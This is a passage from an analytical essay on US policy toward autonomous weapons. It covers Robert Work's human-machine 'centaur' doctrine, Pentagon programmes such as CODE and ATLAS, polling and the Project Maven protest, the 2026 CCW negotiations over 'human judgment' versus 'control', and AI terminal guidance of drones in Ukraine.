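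The missile program survived and grew because the military needed the weapon. The Pentagon's overview of the 2017 budget justified the missile by the need to attack warships in defended airspace. After the Cold War the Navy had filled its launchers with missiles for air defence and for hitting land targets. Gentile and colleagues note that its remaining anti-ship missiles, all versions of the Harpoon, had less range than newer Russian and Chinese ones. Having the crew pick the target ship probably made the missile somewhat less effective, since a missile that found its target gone might otherwise have sunk another warship. But the directive already required senior officials to approve a missile that could switch targets on its own, so the centaur doctrine is not needed to explain why the crew picks the ship.

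The Strategic Capabilities Office addressed the same shortage more cheaply by adapting the SM-6, a missile that ships fire at aircraft and other missiles, to attack ships. The Department of Defense's rules exempted a ship's supervised defences only when used "for local defense", so the exemption did not cover an SM-6 fired at another ship. A person had to choose the target ship unless senior officials approved an autonomous version.

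Perdix, a swarm of tiny drones developed by the Strategic Capabilities Office, was one of three well-known prototypes that gave machines more freedom. In a test in October 2016, Navy fighters released 103 of the drones over California, and the drones decided among themselves how to fly in formation and carry out tasks that people on the ground had set. When it announced the test, the Pentagon said that humans would always be in the loop in its future battle networks. The drones carried no weapons, so this assurance did not constrain their design.

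Sea Hunter, a 132-foot DARPA ship, could cross an ocean with nobody aboard and was originally meant to follow submarines. Work christened it in April 2016 and told reporters that people would make any decision to use offensive force if the Navy ever armed it. The Navy had still not armed it by early 2023, when Breaking Defense listed it among the programmes that were still experimental. Sea Hunter is therefore a poor example of restraint, because Work's promise applied to a weapon that did not yet exist.

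DARPA's CODE project, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, went furthest towards machines that fight without a reliable communications link. Its software let one person supervise a group of drones that could share what they saw, divide up a mission and carry on when jamming cut most of their communications. DARPA expected such drones to find and engage targets under rules of engagement commanders had set in advance. The agency tested the software over Arizona and handed it to the Navy in 2019.

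A person supervising several drones over a failing link can't be relied on to approve each attack, so CODE made its human operator much more like a commander who sets a plan than a pilot who fires each weapon. The doctrine did not prevent this research, and the Third Offset's emphasis on jammed battlefields was, if anything, a reason to fund it. The directive did not yet apply to the research.

The Navy, by contrast, gave up its plan for a carrier drone that could strike targets while Work was deputy secretary. In 2008, Work and a colleague, Thomas Ehrhard, had published the case for an uncrewed combat aircraft that could fly from carriers. The Navy later planned a drone for both surveillance and strikes, but officials disagreed for years about whether it should be a stealthy bomber or a cheaper surveillance aircraft. In the budget of February 2016, the Navy dropped it in favour of an uncrewed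 tanker, the MQ-25, and Boeing won the contract in 2018.

The Navy's practical needs are enough to explain why the Pentagon gave up an armed drone for a tanker, although the timing, just as its leaders were promising human control, makes the choice look like restraint. The Navy was using its own fighters to refuel other fighters, and the Pentagon's budget overview warned of a "looming strike-fighter shortage in the 2020s". A drone tanker would free those fighters for combat and would be simpler to build. The change also went against what the strategy's leading advocate had wanted eight years earlier, which suggests that a deputy secretary's enthusiasm could do little against a service's immediate needs.

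The Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) is the one case in which public worry about autonomy clearly produced an official response. In early 2019 the Army invited companies to help develop the system, which would let the crews of armoured vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than they could by hand. After news reports presented it as a step towards killer robots, the Army reworded its notice to companies.

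The added text stated that the project remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and that the notice did not change policy. Army engineers said separately that a gunner would still have to press a trigger to fire. As they described it, the system was semi-autonomous, with software proposing targets and a soldier approving each shot. None of these programmes came closer to the strong form of Work's promise. But the new wording referred back to a 2012 rule and added no duty to obtain a soldier's consent. The gunner would also already be in the vehicle, with no radio link for an enemy to jam, so requiring a trigger pull would slow firing very little.

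### Why nobody seems to have needed a senior review

The public record of senior reviews before 2023 is mostly a Pentagon spokesperson's statement in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. That statement covers more than six years under the 2012 rules, including the whole of the Third Offset.

There is almost no evidence from the next four years. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials, like the one Human Rights Watch had asked, would not discuss particular weapons, and that they did not explain why they had become less open than in 2019. In August 2023 a senior official told DefenseScoop that the department had started the process under the revised directive, but that the details were classified. He may have meant that reviews were under way, or only that officials were applying the new procedures.

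A rule can leave a record like this by deterring people from proposing weapons. Scharre described confusion over how to start a review and whom to ask, which would have given a programme manager with a deadline a reason to ask engineers for a semi-autonomous weapon instead. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, likewise saw the revision as a road map for getting through the review.

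Alternatively, no programme may have reached the point of needing a review. The directive does not require one for experiments, and according to Breaking Defense even the most advanced autonomous projects were still experimental in early 2023. Perdix, Sea Hunter and CODE were all experiments. The anti-ship missiles needed no review because people chose their targets, and the MQ-25 needed none because it was a tanker.

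Breaking Defense also raised the possibility that the deputy secretary had waived the review for some weapon. This is the least likely possibility, since there are no known reports of an American offensive weapon that would have needed the waiver.

The lack of need explains every programme described above, whether or not the doctrine deterred managers from proposing weapons. Ruling out that deterrence would take testimony from managers who had considered proposing one. Scharre comes closest to providing such testimony, but he did not name a weapon that anyone had given up.

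An increase in proposals after the Pentagon clarified the procedure in 2023 could suggest that the unclear procedure had deterred them. But the increase would be hard to interpret, because the war in Ukraine and better software also encouraged proposals at that time. If proposals were deterred, the cause was the directive or its bad drafting, not the centaur doctrine.

### Habit, money and what the services wanted

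Some officers thought the military's habits of command, more than its procedures, were holding autonomy back. Andrew Massie, a British air force pilot working on strategy at US Air Force headquarters, gave the clearest version of this view in *Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016). He thought American commanders were too used to close control to get much out of machines that could act alone.

Massie's argument starts from the idea that making a machine autonomous means delegating to it, by authorising it to decide something within set bounds. People delegate most to those they trust, and trust depends on how predictable the result is. An airliner's autopilot does a repetitive job in a stable environment, so pilots switch it on and monitor it. In combat, a thinking enemy keeps changing the problem, so trust falls and commanders supervise more closely. The closest supervision is remote control,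 in which the machine decides nothing. Massie's example was the Predator and Reaper drones, which crews flew by hand from the ground. He compared commanders to a new flying instructor who gives a novice student direct orders because the instructor's own life depends on the result.

The habit of centralizing decisions had grown stronger during 15 years of American operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Massie wrote that senior headquarters had largely kept decisions on lethal force for themselves, under very restrictive rules of engagement. A war against a major power would make that impossible, because units would be scattered and their communications under attack. To use autonomous machines well, the military would first have to get used to trusting its junior officers, and he called such delegation "antithetical to our current practice".

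He also pointed out that a person expected to take over when an automated system fails needs all the skill and awareness required to do the job without it. This is a problem for the centaur because keeping a human as a backup may not reduce staffing or training, and a backup without that awareness is of little use.

Massie's account explains why an air force with thousands of hours of drone experience kept flying its drones by remote control, and why a project such as CODE could succeed technically without quickly changing how units fought. But on his account, the centaur doctrine deserves no credit for restraint. The habit of control was older than Work's speeches, and Massie treated the Third Offset as a reason to break it. He wanted commanders to control less, and instead set a mission and let people and machines carry it out.

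Work himself left room for that. In May 2016, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, he told an audience at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, that he preferred to think of Iron Man, a human in control of a machine that makes him more powerful, rather than the Terminator. He also said, "We don't have an endpoint in this," and added that the department would see what it could do and how its people reacted. A service can't easily turn that into a permanent requirement, because the right mix of human and machine still has to be found by trial.

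Money, immature technology and the services' own priorities explain much of what Massie attributed to culture, and he conceded some of this himself. He thought autonomous weapons had a niche, but that enemies could defeat them too easily and that developing them would take a lot of time and money. If the weapons were fragile in combat, commanders were sensible not to trust them. Massie's own framework treats low trust as the right response when results are uncertain, so it is hard to use that distrust as evidence that culture was the obstacle.

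The RAND history by Gentile and colleagues has more direct evidence about money. Several officials they interviewed described strong resistance from the services, which feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Selva agreed that Work thought the services cared too much about the size of their forces. Jim McCarthy, who worked on the Navy's plans for future capabilities, said the Navy accepted the need to modernise but had to keep its existing fleet and programmes going, and could do more only if it were willing to "stop doing something".

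McCarthy also said that the Navy had already been moving towards long-range missiles, dispersed operations and uncrewed vessels. The Third Offset may therefore have formalised purchases that the Navy already intended to make, while lacking the money to force through ones the Navy didn't want. Carter and Work seem to have understood this. At the end of the Obama administration they made modest requests that had a chance of success, mostly to get more use out of existing weapons, and did not try to start major programmes.

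Others doubted that the military should rely on autonomy. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, wrote that it was not obvious how autonomy and artificial intelligence would offset an opponent's strength, or that the United States would keep an advantage in them. If they did work, he thought, the military would need profound changes in organisation and doctrine. Massie agrees that such changes would be needed, and this part of Massie's case holds up best, because buying a machine that can act alone achieves little if its commander insists on approving everything it does.

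Money and service preference are still the stronger explanation, because they account for particular decisions, such as the MQ-25. Massie named no programme that was cancelled or cut back because of a commander's need for control. Habit probably affected how the services used drones more than which ones they bought.

### How the programmes fare on the four tests

The Pentagon is not known to have refused any programme for giving a machine too much authority. Outsiders might never hear of a refusal, so this is only moderate evidence against the doctrine's influence. ATLAS comes closest to a redesign, but the Army changed a notice about the programme, and no one has shown that it changed the system itself.

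Requirements for human consent are slightly better evidence that the doctrine affected design. Crews chose the targets of the anti-ship missiles, which may have made the missiles less effective, and the ATLAS gunner kept a trigger. But these roles went no further than the 2012 directive, and there is no public example of a service that wanted a more autonomous version and held back because of what Work had promised. If one exists, it could be among the $6 billion or more of classified work, which is a third of the plan and presumably includes some of the most sensitive weapons. This gap in the evidence is substantial and doesn't support either side.

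Each case has another possible explanation. The prototypes were too immature to arm, the Navy was short of fighters, and the services already wanted longer-range missiles. The doctrine's defenders can fairly reply that a limit and a practical reason may lead to the same choice, and that officials who believed in human control would naturally choose projects that respected it. Work's three demonstration projects fit that description. But this argument is about leaders' preferences, which would not have stopped anyone who preferred something else.

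American experience from 2015 to 2022 can hardly show whether the limit would have survived pressure. Most of the enemies the United States fought in those years could not jam its drones or shoot down many of its aircraft, so commanders lost little by waiting for a person to look at a target. Work had feared from the beginning that the communications link would fail and that the enemy would hand more of the decision to machines, but American forces did not yet have to face those conditions on any scale.

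## Did the promise of human control reassure the public, engineers and allies?

The centaur doctrine left few traces in weapons programmes up to 2022, but a promise can be politically useful without changing any weapons. Robert Work plainly wanted to calm fears of killer robots, though it is much less clear that he succeeded. Thousands of Google employees rejected a similar assurance in 2018, and public opinion researchers have mostly asked other questions. Several allied governments accepted the American position, partly because they wanted the same freedom for their own weapons.

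### What the speeches were for

On 10 September 2015 Work explained the Third Offset at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, while the British government was reviewing its own defence plans. According to Defense News, he admitted that "human-machine collaboration" could be intimidating and that many people heard it as "you're going to have killer robots". He responded with the example of freestyle chess, saying that a human and a machine together would beat either alone 70 percent of the time.

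The chess example gave a worried listener a tactical reason for keeping a person in the team. It didn't address whether a machine ought to kill, the question "killer robots" usually brings to mind. Work's refusal to delegate lethal authority, which he stated more fully the next year, was a better answer to that worry.

He also told the audience that every NATO country needed new ideas as powerful as Follow-on Forces Attack, the alliance's Cold War plan for hitting Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. Britain could fight alongside American forces in the most demanding operations, while other allies might contribute cheaper technology or new ways of fighting. A government that agreed to contribute would have to defend the decision to its parliament, which is easier if the machines are partners and people stay in charge.

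Work offered a similar assurance at the Air Force Association's 2016 conference, telling the audience that the Pentagon was not trying to create "Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he described the aim as enhancing and accelerating human control of forces. In the same speech he asked industry to be a true partner. "Accelerating" fits awkwardly with a promise of control, because a commander who must decide faster has less time to question what the machine recommends.

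The speeches are good evidence that Work meant to reassure people and needed their cooperation. They do little to show that he was acting in bad faith, since an official who believed in human control would have wanted to say so to the same audiences.

### What surveys have measured

In a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, commissioned by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26 percent favoured them. Under the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war, people remain protected by "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. Campaigners for a ban therefore had a legal reason to care about such figures, since widespread public opposition might show what that conscience demands.

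Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09, challenged this use of polls in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). He argued that earlier surveys had asked about the weapons without saying who else had them or what they were for. He ran two survey experiments on Americans in which he varied the circumstances. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops.

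Horowitz concluded that researchers should make only modest claims about what the public thinks of a technology it has never seen. His results also limit what a promise of human control could have achieved. If fear of a rival and concern for soldiers reduce opposition even without such a promise, a fall in opposition during a war would not show that anyone believed it.

In a later study, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. People who already distrust such machines may also choose to watch more of these films. In either case, Work's denial of Skynet addressed a fear that at least some people have.

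In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with a large American sample, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested whether people opposed autonomous weapons because the weapons might make mistakes, because it would be unclear who was responsible, or because being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended strongly on whether respondents believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons operated by people. The researchers found limited evidence that concern for dignity drove opposition. A record of accurate performance might therefore win over more Americans than a promise of human control.

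When asked directly, though, opponents of autonomous weapons give moral reasons. In late 2020, the polling company Ipsos surveyed almost 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It described the weapons as able to select and attack targets without human intervention, and 62 percent opposed their use in war, while 21 percent supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable. People don't always know what drives their opinions, so these answers don't necessarily contradict the experiment. Still, Work's promise was designed to meet the most common objection in the poll.

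None of these studies tested the effect of the promise itself. To do that, researchers would need to tell one randomly chosen group that officials guarantee human control, tell another group nothing, and compare their answers. A third group could read what the directive requires. A preference for remotely piloted drones over autonomous ones shows that people value human control, but not that they trust the Pentagon to keep it.

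Polling over time gives little sign of reassurance either. In 2018, Ipsos found that 61 percent of respondents across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, nearly the same share as in 2020. But few respondents can have heard an American deputy defense secretary's think-tank speech, and both polls came before drones dominated the war in Ukraine, which may have changed opinions in either direction.

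### Google's engineers and the Pentagon's principles

The reaction of software engineers mattered most to the Pentagon, because commercial firms led in artificial intelligence. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping with Project Maven, the effort to process drone footage that Work had set up a year earlier. Google's software recognised objects in the images. The company said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

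Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the technology would not operate drones or launch weapons. More than 3,000 employees still signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They argued that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building weapons but left room for other military work.

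The Google employees' protest against Maven is the nearest thing to a direct test of the centaur argument on a sceptical audience, and the argument failed to persuade them. Maven was human-machine collaboration in its mildest form, since the software only pointed things out to an analyst. The signers distrusted what would come next, and reasonably, because the assurance they were given did not bind the Pentagon. The test is limited because the assurance came from Google's managers, many signers objected to any military work, and they were a small part of the company's workforce. A firmer guarantee about lethal decisions might have satisfied only some of them.

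The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, proposed a set of ethical principles in October 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020. The principles require artificial intelligence to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for the system. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

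These principles addressed engineers' fears that the military would field software nobody understood or could turn off. They did not address fears that the software would help to kill people, because the principles apply to targeting as well as payroll. On lethal force, they repeated the flexible language of Directive 3000.09 and extended it to all artificial intelligence.

It is doubtful that the principles brought engineers back. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025, but its executives attributed the change to global competition over artificial intelligence. Policy assurances were still not enough for Anthropic, another supplier. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the company sought contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon resisted them.

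### "Judgment" or "control" in Geneva

Other governments could ask for more than a promise of human control, because they were discussing a treaty. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Much of the argument has been over the difference between "human control" and "human judgment", the directive's term. "Human control" suggests that a person can direct or stop the weapon, or at least limit what it does. "Human judgment" can come much earlier, from the commander who orders the attack. Many states wanted a binding requirement for meaningful human control, but the United States preferred its own wording.

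For several years the difference did not prevent modest agreement. In 2019 the states adopted 11 guiding principles, which the United States had helped to draft, including that people cannot pass responsibility to machines. But at the review conference of December 2021 most members wanted to negotiate new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel above all for preventing this. The United States had instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the American delegation argued that a non-binding text would help to clarify existing law and promote responsible behaviour.

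The United States then took this approach outside the convention by launching the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration lists good practices that governments can endorse without taking on any legal duty. More than 50 had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left that out.

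The declaration is the best evidence that the American approach appealed to allies. A government that endorsed it could show its public that it had standards without giving up any weapon. But because endorsement required so little, it is a weak sign of trust in American promises. Washington's interest in such texts did not last. In 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military artificial intelligence, apparently from a later summit in the same series. According to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, their refusal made other countries hesitate.

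Meanwhile the Geneva talks had moved towards a detailed text, under a mandate that ran from 2024 to 2026. The wording changed several times:

| Date | Wording | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09 |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Draft under negotiation |
| March 2026 | "good faith human judgement and care" | American proposal |
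| September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Chair's compromise |

The December draft, CCW GGE (2025), also set out how states should achieve this. A human should assess the legal obligations that apply to an attack, particularly with regard to the effects of the weapon selecting and engaging targets. Those responsible should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These measures did not require a person to approve each shot. The limits on time and area resemble those in the Pentagon's directive.

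At the March session, the Lieber Institute reported, the American delegation explicitly rejected the term "human control". The delegation's substitute wording echoed the "judgment and care" of the 2020 ethics principles. The delegation argued that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would handicap a force whose enemies observe no such limit. It also held that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever term the treaty uses for their role. As in 2016, it said the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

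### What changed in September 2026

By August the draft required "human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep that detail. It also defended a requirement that the weapons select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons designed to target people.

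When the last session began on 31 August, the chair offered "control and human judgment". In this new order, "human" describes only the judgment, so software or a weapon's design could supply the control. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase might imply continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a military needs. Canada and Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one, which Greece read as still meaning that people exercise the control. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that "human" should apply to both words.

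The United States was not alone in resisting strict human control, and some of its allies had practical arguments for doing so. Singapore, which is not a treaty ally, objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate cited air defence, where nobody would have time to intervene. Even the Red Cross agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, only control of its effects in a particular attack.

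The next cuts are harder to defend on practical grounds. The Washington Post reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) reported that the two delegations had also removed a provision on ethics and requirements that the systems work "predictably" and "reliably".

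The significance of the review requirement depends on its exact wording. The nearest provision in the December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations, which a commander could do before launch. Reports that describe a person verifying each target before a strike suggest a stronger requirement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the cuts, but not the review requirement. It says the final report still affirmed that the law requires human control and judgment.

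Two of those words, "traceable" and "reliable," appear in the Pentagon's own ethics principles. Directive 3000.09 also requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected. American diplomats therefore helped delete from an international text some of the standards that the department says it follows at home. A government can sincerely hold itself to a standard and still refuse to let other states enforce it. But allies who wanted assurance that the standard would outlast the current administration had reason to be disappointed.

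The final text only partly follows American categories. On the last day the chair recorded the understanding that the text covers any system capable of acting autonomously, whatever its designers intended, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. The directive, by contrast, relies partly on users' intentions. The two agree closely on groups of targets, because the chair also said that a category of targets does not count as a group that people have selected. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" did not require constant direct human control.

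On 5 September the 128 states adopted the non-binding text, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) described as a possible path to international rules. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that now supported negotiating a binding treaty. Of these, 70 belonged to the convention, a majority of its members.

### The November conference

A review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November was to decide whether to begin those negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states had called for a strict mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relayed reporting by the Guardian. Under that mandate, experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol. France, Germany and Italy joined the call, but Britain did not.

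Delegates talked through the final night and finished on 21 November without a binding mandate. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

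Russia did the most to prevent a stronger outcome. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately stalled, while the Americans sought a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The Americans still would not commit to a binding treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate, pointing out that states have negotiated whole treaties in 15 months.

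Allied governments were divided. The same report put Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that opposed binding rules, and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* gave the same list from the same Guardian article. That is hard to reconcile with French and German support for a mandate in October, unless both countries wanted negotiations but preferred a non-binding result. Belgium, a NATO member, and New Zealand were among the seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and more than 100 states wanted new law.

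### Was the promise useful to allies?

Defenders of the American position can argue that the United States hid nothing. The directive was public and set human judgment as its standard, and American diplomats openly rejected the term "control" for years. Allied officials who read the documents knew that the Pentagon had not guaranteed human approval of every attack. On this view, the promise was useful because allies could rely on commanders staying responsible, lawyers reviewing weapons and someone thinking about the use of force before it happened. Allies could adopt the same standard for their own air defences, and their forces could fight beside American ones without arguing over whether each machine broke a treaty.

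The dispute over words also seems to have mattered less to allies than to campaigners. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would gain from shared restraint but fears that a less scrupulous enemy will exploit it. Allies that rely on American protection have an interest in American weapons being effective. For them, reassurance may have meant that the United States would keep its military edge and use it responsibly, and the centaur idea promised both.

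That defence works for governments, which have lawyers to read directives. It works less well for the public and outside observers, who can easily think the language promises more than the policy contains. The Lieber Institute's essay, which is largely sympathetic to the American position, interprets the directive's standard as requiring that operators be able to intervene and override a weapon when necessary. The directive does not require this of an autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved to operate without supervision. If specialists can read a stronger guarantee into the phrase, people who had only heard Work's speeches probably did too.

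The same essay also expresses doubt that human judgment will survive a long war. Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as potential targets, and some operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. American rules differ, but the case shows that a military can have a person approve strikes without getting much judgment from them. Reassurance based on a person's presence is weakest under that kind of pressure, and allies had no agreed way to check whether people were exercising the promised judgment.

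## What does terminal guidance in Ukraine show about human control when the radio link fails?

Robert Work expected enemies to attack the data link between people and their machines, and Russia and Ukraine have both done so on a huge scale. Jamming has cut so many drones off from their pilots that both armies now rely on terminal guidance, software that steers a drone to its target over the last part of its flight. In the most common version, a person picks the target before the software takes over. A few weapons seem to look for targets on their own, and the best documented of these are Russian.

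### Why remote control fails near the target

Drones now carry out most strikes at the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share at about 95 percent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Many are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers flood the radio frequencies with noise, which can cut off the pilot's commands, the video, or both.

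Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She found that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, while larger transmitters cover wider areas from further back. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers add to the interference. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

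A pilot may control a drone for nearly the whole flight and lose control just before it hits. Software gets round portable jammers if it locks on to the target before the drone comes within their range. By early 2025, according to Bondar, the software could recognise targets from an average of about 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. At 20 metres a second, a drone would take 50 seconds to cover that kilometre, and during that time the attack may depend entirely on what the pilot saw before the lock.

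The pilot sees a target best from close up, where the jamming is also worst, so a pilot who locks on early, from further away, has to decide from a poorer picture.

### Who decides what in a strike

CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes an attack by a drone unit of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade. A reconnaissance drone detected movement at a tree line and zoomed in on a Russian vehicle. The unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, ordered a strike, and a drone took off about 20 kilometres away. The radio link became patchy as the drone approached, but its lock held and it dived on the vehicle. Other drones then confirmed the hit.

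In strikes like this one, people and software usually divide the work as follows:

| Stage | The person | The software | Can the person call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Watches reconnaissance video and orders a strike | May point out objects | Yes |
| Flying there | Steers the drone | May hold its course through a jammed area | While the link works |
| Choosing | Marks the target | May draw boxes around candidates | Yes |
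| Final run | May make small corrections | Follows the target and steers | Only if the link survives |

Software already does more of the work of choosing targets. The German newspaper Bild analysed strike videos from Ukraine's Azov corps in which software drew green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around those it had already recognised. A target turned red only after the operator approved the attack, according to OSINTukraine (2025).

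With one widely used guidance system that Bondar examined, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path slightly after it locks onto a target, as long as the signal holds. If the signal fails, which is the situation engineers developed the software for, nobody can stop the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The Pentagon's rules would still class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

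The drone also has to stay on the target the operator chose. Bondar's later study, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), covers the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. Once the operator has locked on, its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognising whether it is a tank or a van. The software could presumably switch to a similar object nearby. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly reported in June 2025 that drones on both sides could memorise the image of a target but could not tell targets apart by themselves. This limitation does help to keep people in charge, since a drone that can't tell a tank from a van is bad at finding targets by itself.

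### How much the software improves the odds

If each drone hits with probability *p* and one attempt does not affect the next, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit. The hit rates below come from Bondar's interviews in Ukraine.

| Who guides the final run | Reported hit rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, in most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | 7–10 |
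| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Software, after the target is confirmed | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

A unit that wants a 90 percent chance of at least one hit needs more drones than the average number per hit. It would need 15 at a hit rate of 15 percent but only two at 75 percent. Pilots would probably do worse than that against a protected vehicle, because a jammer that stops the first drone is likely to stop the next.

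Bondar wrote that the software makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but this holds only if the pilots it replaces hit about 20 percent of the time, the top of her comparison range. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the gain is between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Kirichenko (2025) similarly reports that success rates for FPV drones rise from 30–50 percent to about 80 percent. Much of the benefit thus comes from letting ordinary soldiers do what only the best pilots could before, and Bondar reported that soldiers could learn to use the software in half an hour to a day.

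The improvement is also cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $50 to $100. If a $100 module raised a good pilot's hit rate from 40 to 75 percent, it would reduce the cost per hit for any drone that costs more than about $115. An army short of money and pilots would want this software even if nobody were jamming its drones.

But these hit rates are estimates from people who made or used the drones. Bondar reported that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the 70–80 percent figure, but she cited no count of launches and hits. They counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, so a drone aimed at a tank would probably hit it, but not necessarily where it could destroy it. The rates also leave out what happened when a drone missed, including whether it hit the wrong vehicle.

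Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported the best public test of terminal guidance in September 2026, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Brave1 is the government's defence technology cluster. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in three attempts.

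That result fits the interviewees' figures but doesn't confirm them. A company whose drones hit 75 percent of the time would have an 84 percent chance of passing, so we would expect about six of seven such companies to pass. But if every company's true hit rate were only 60 percent, at least six of the seven would still pass nearly a quarter of the time. The ministry didn't say that it had jammed the drones, and presumably nobody was shooting at them.

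Makers' claims seem to run somewhat ahead of what soldiers get. Companies told Bondar in early 2025 that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 64 or even 80 kilometres an hour. Around mid-2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The 2026 trial suggests the claim has since become much more realistic. It is safest to read makers' figures as what a drone can do in good conditions with a trained crew.

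### From a small share of drones to mass use

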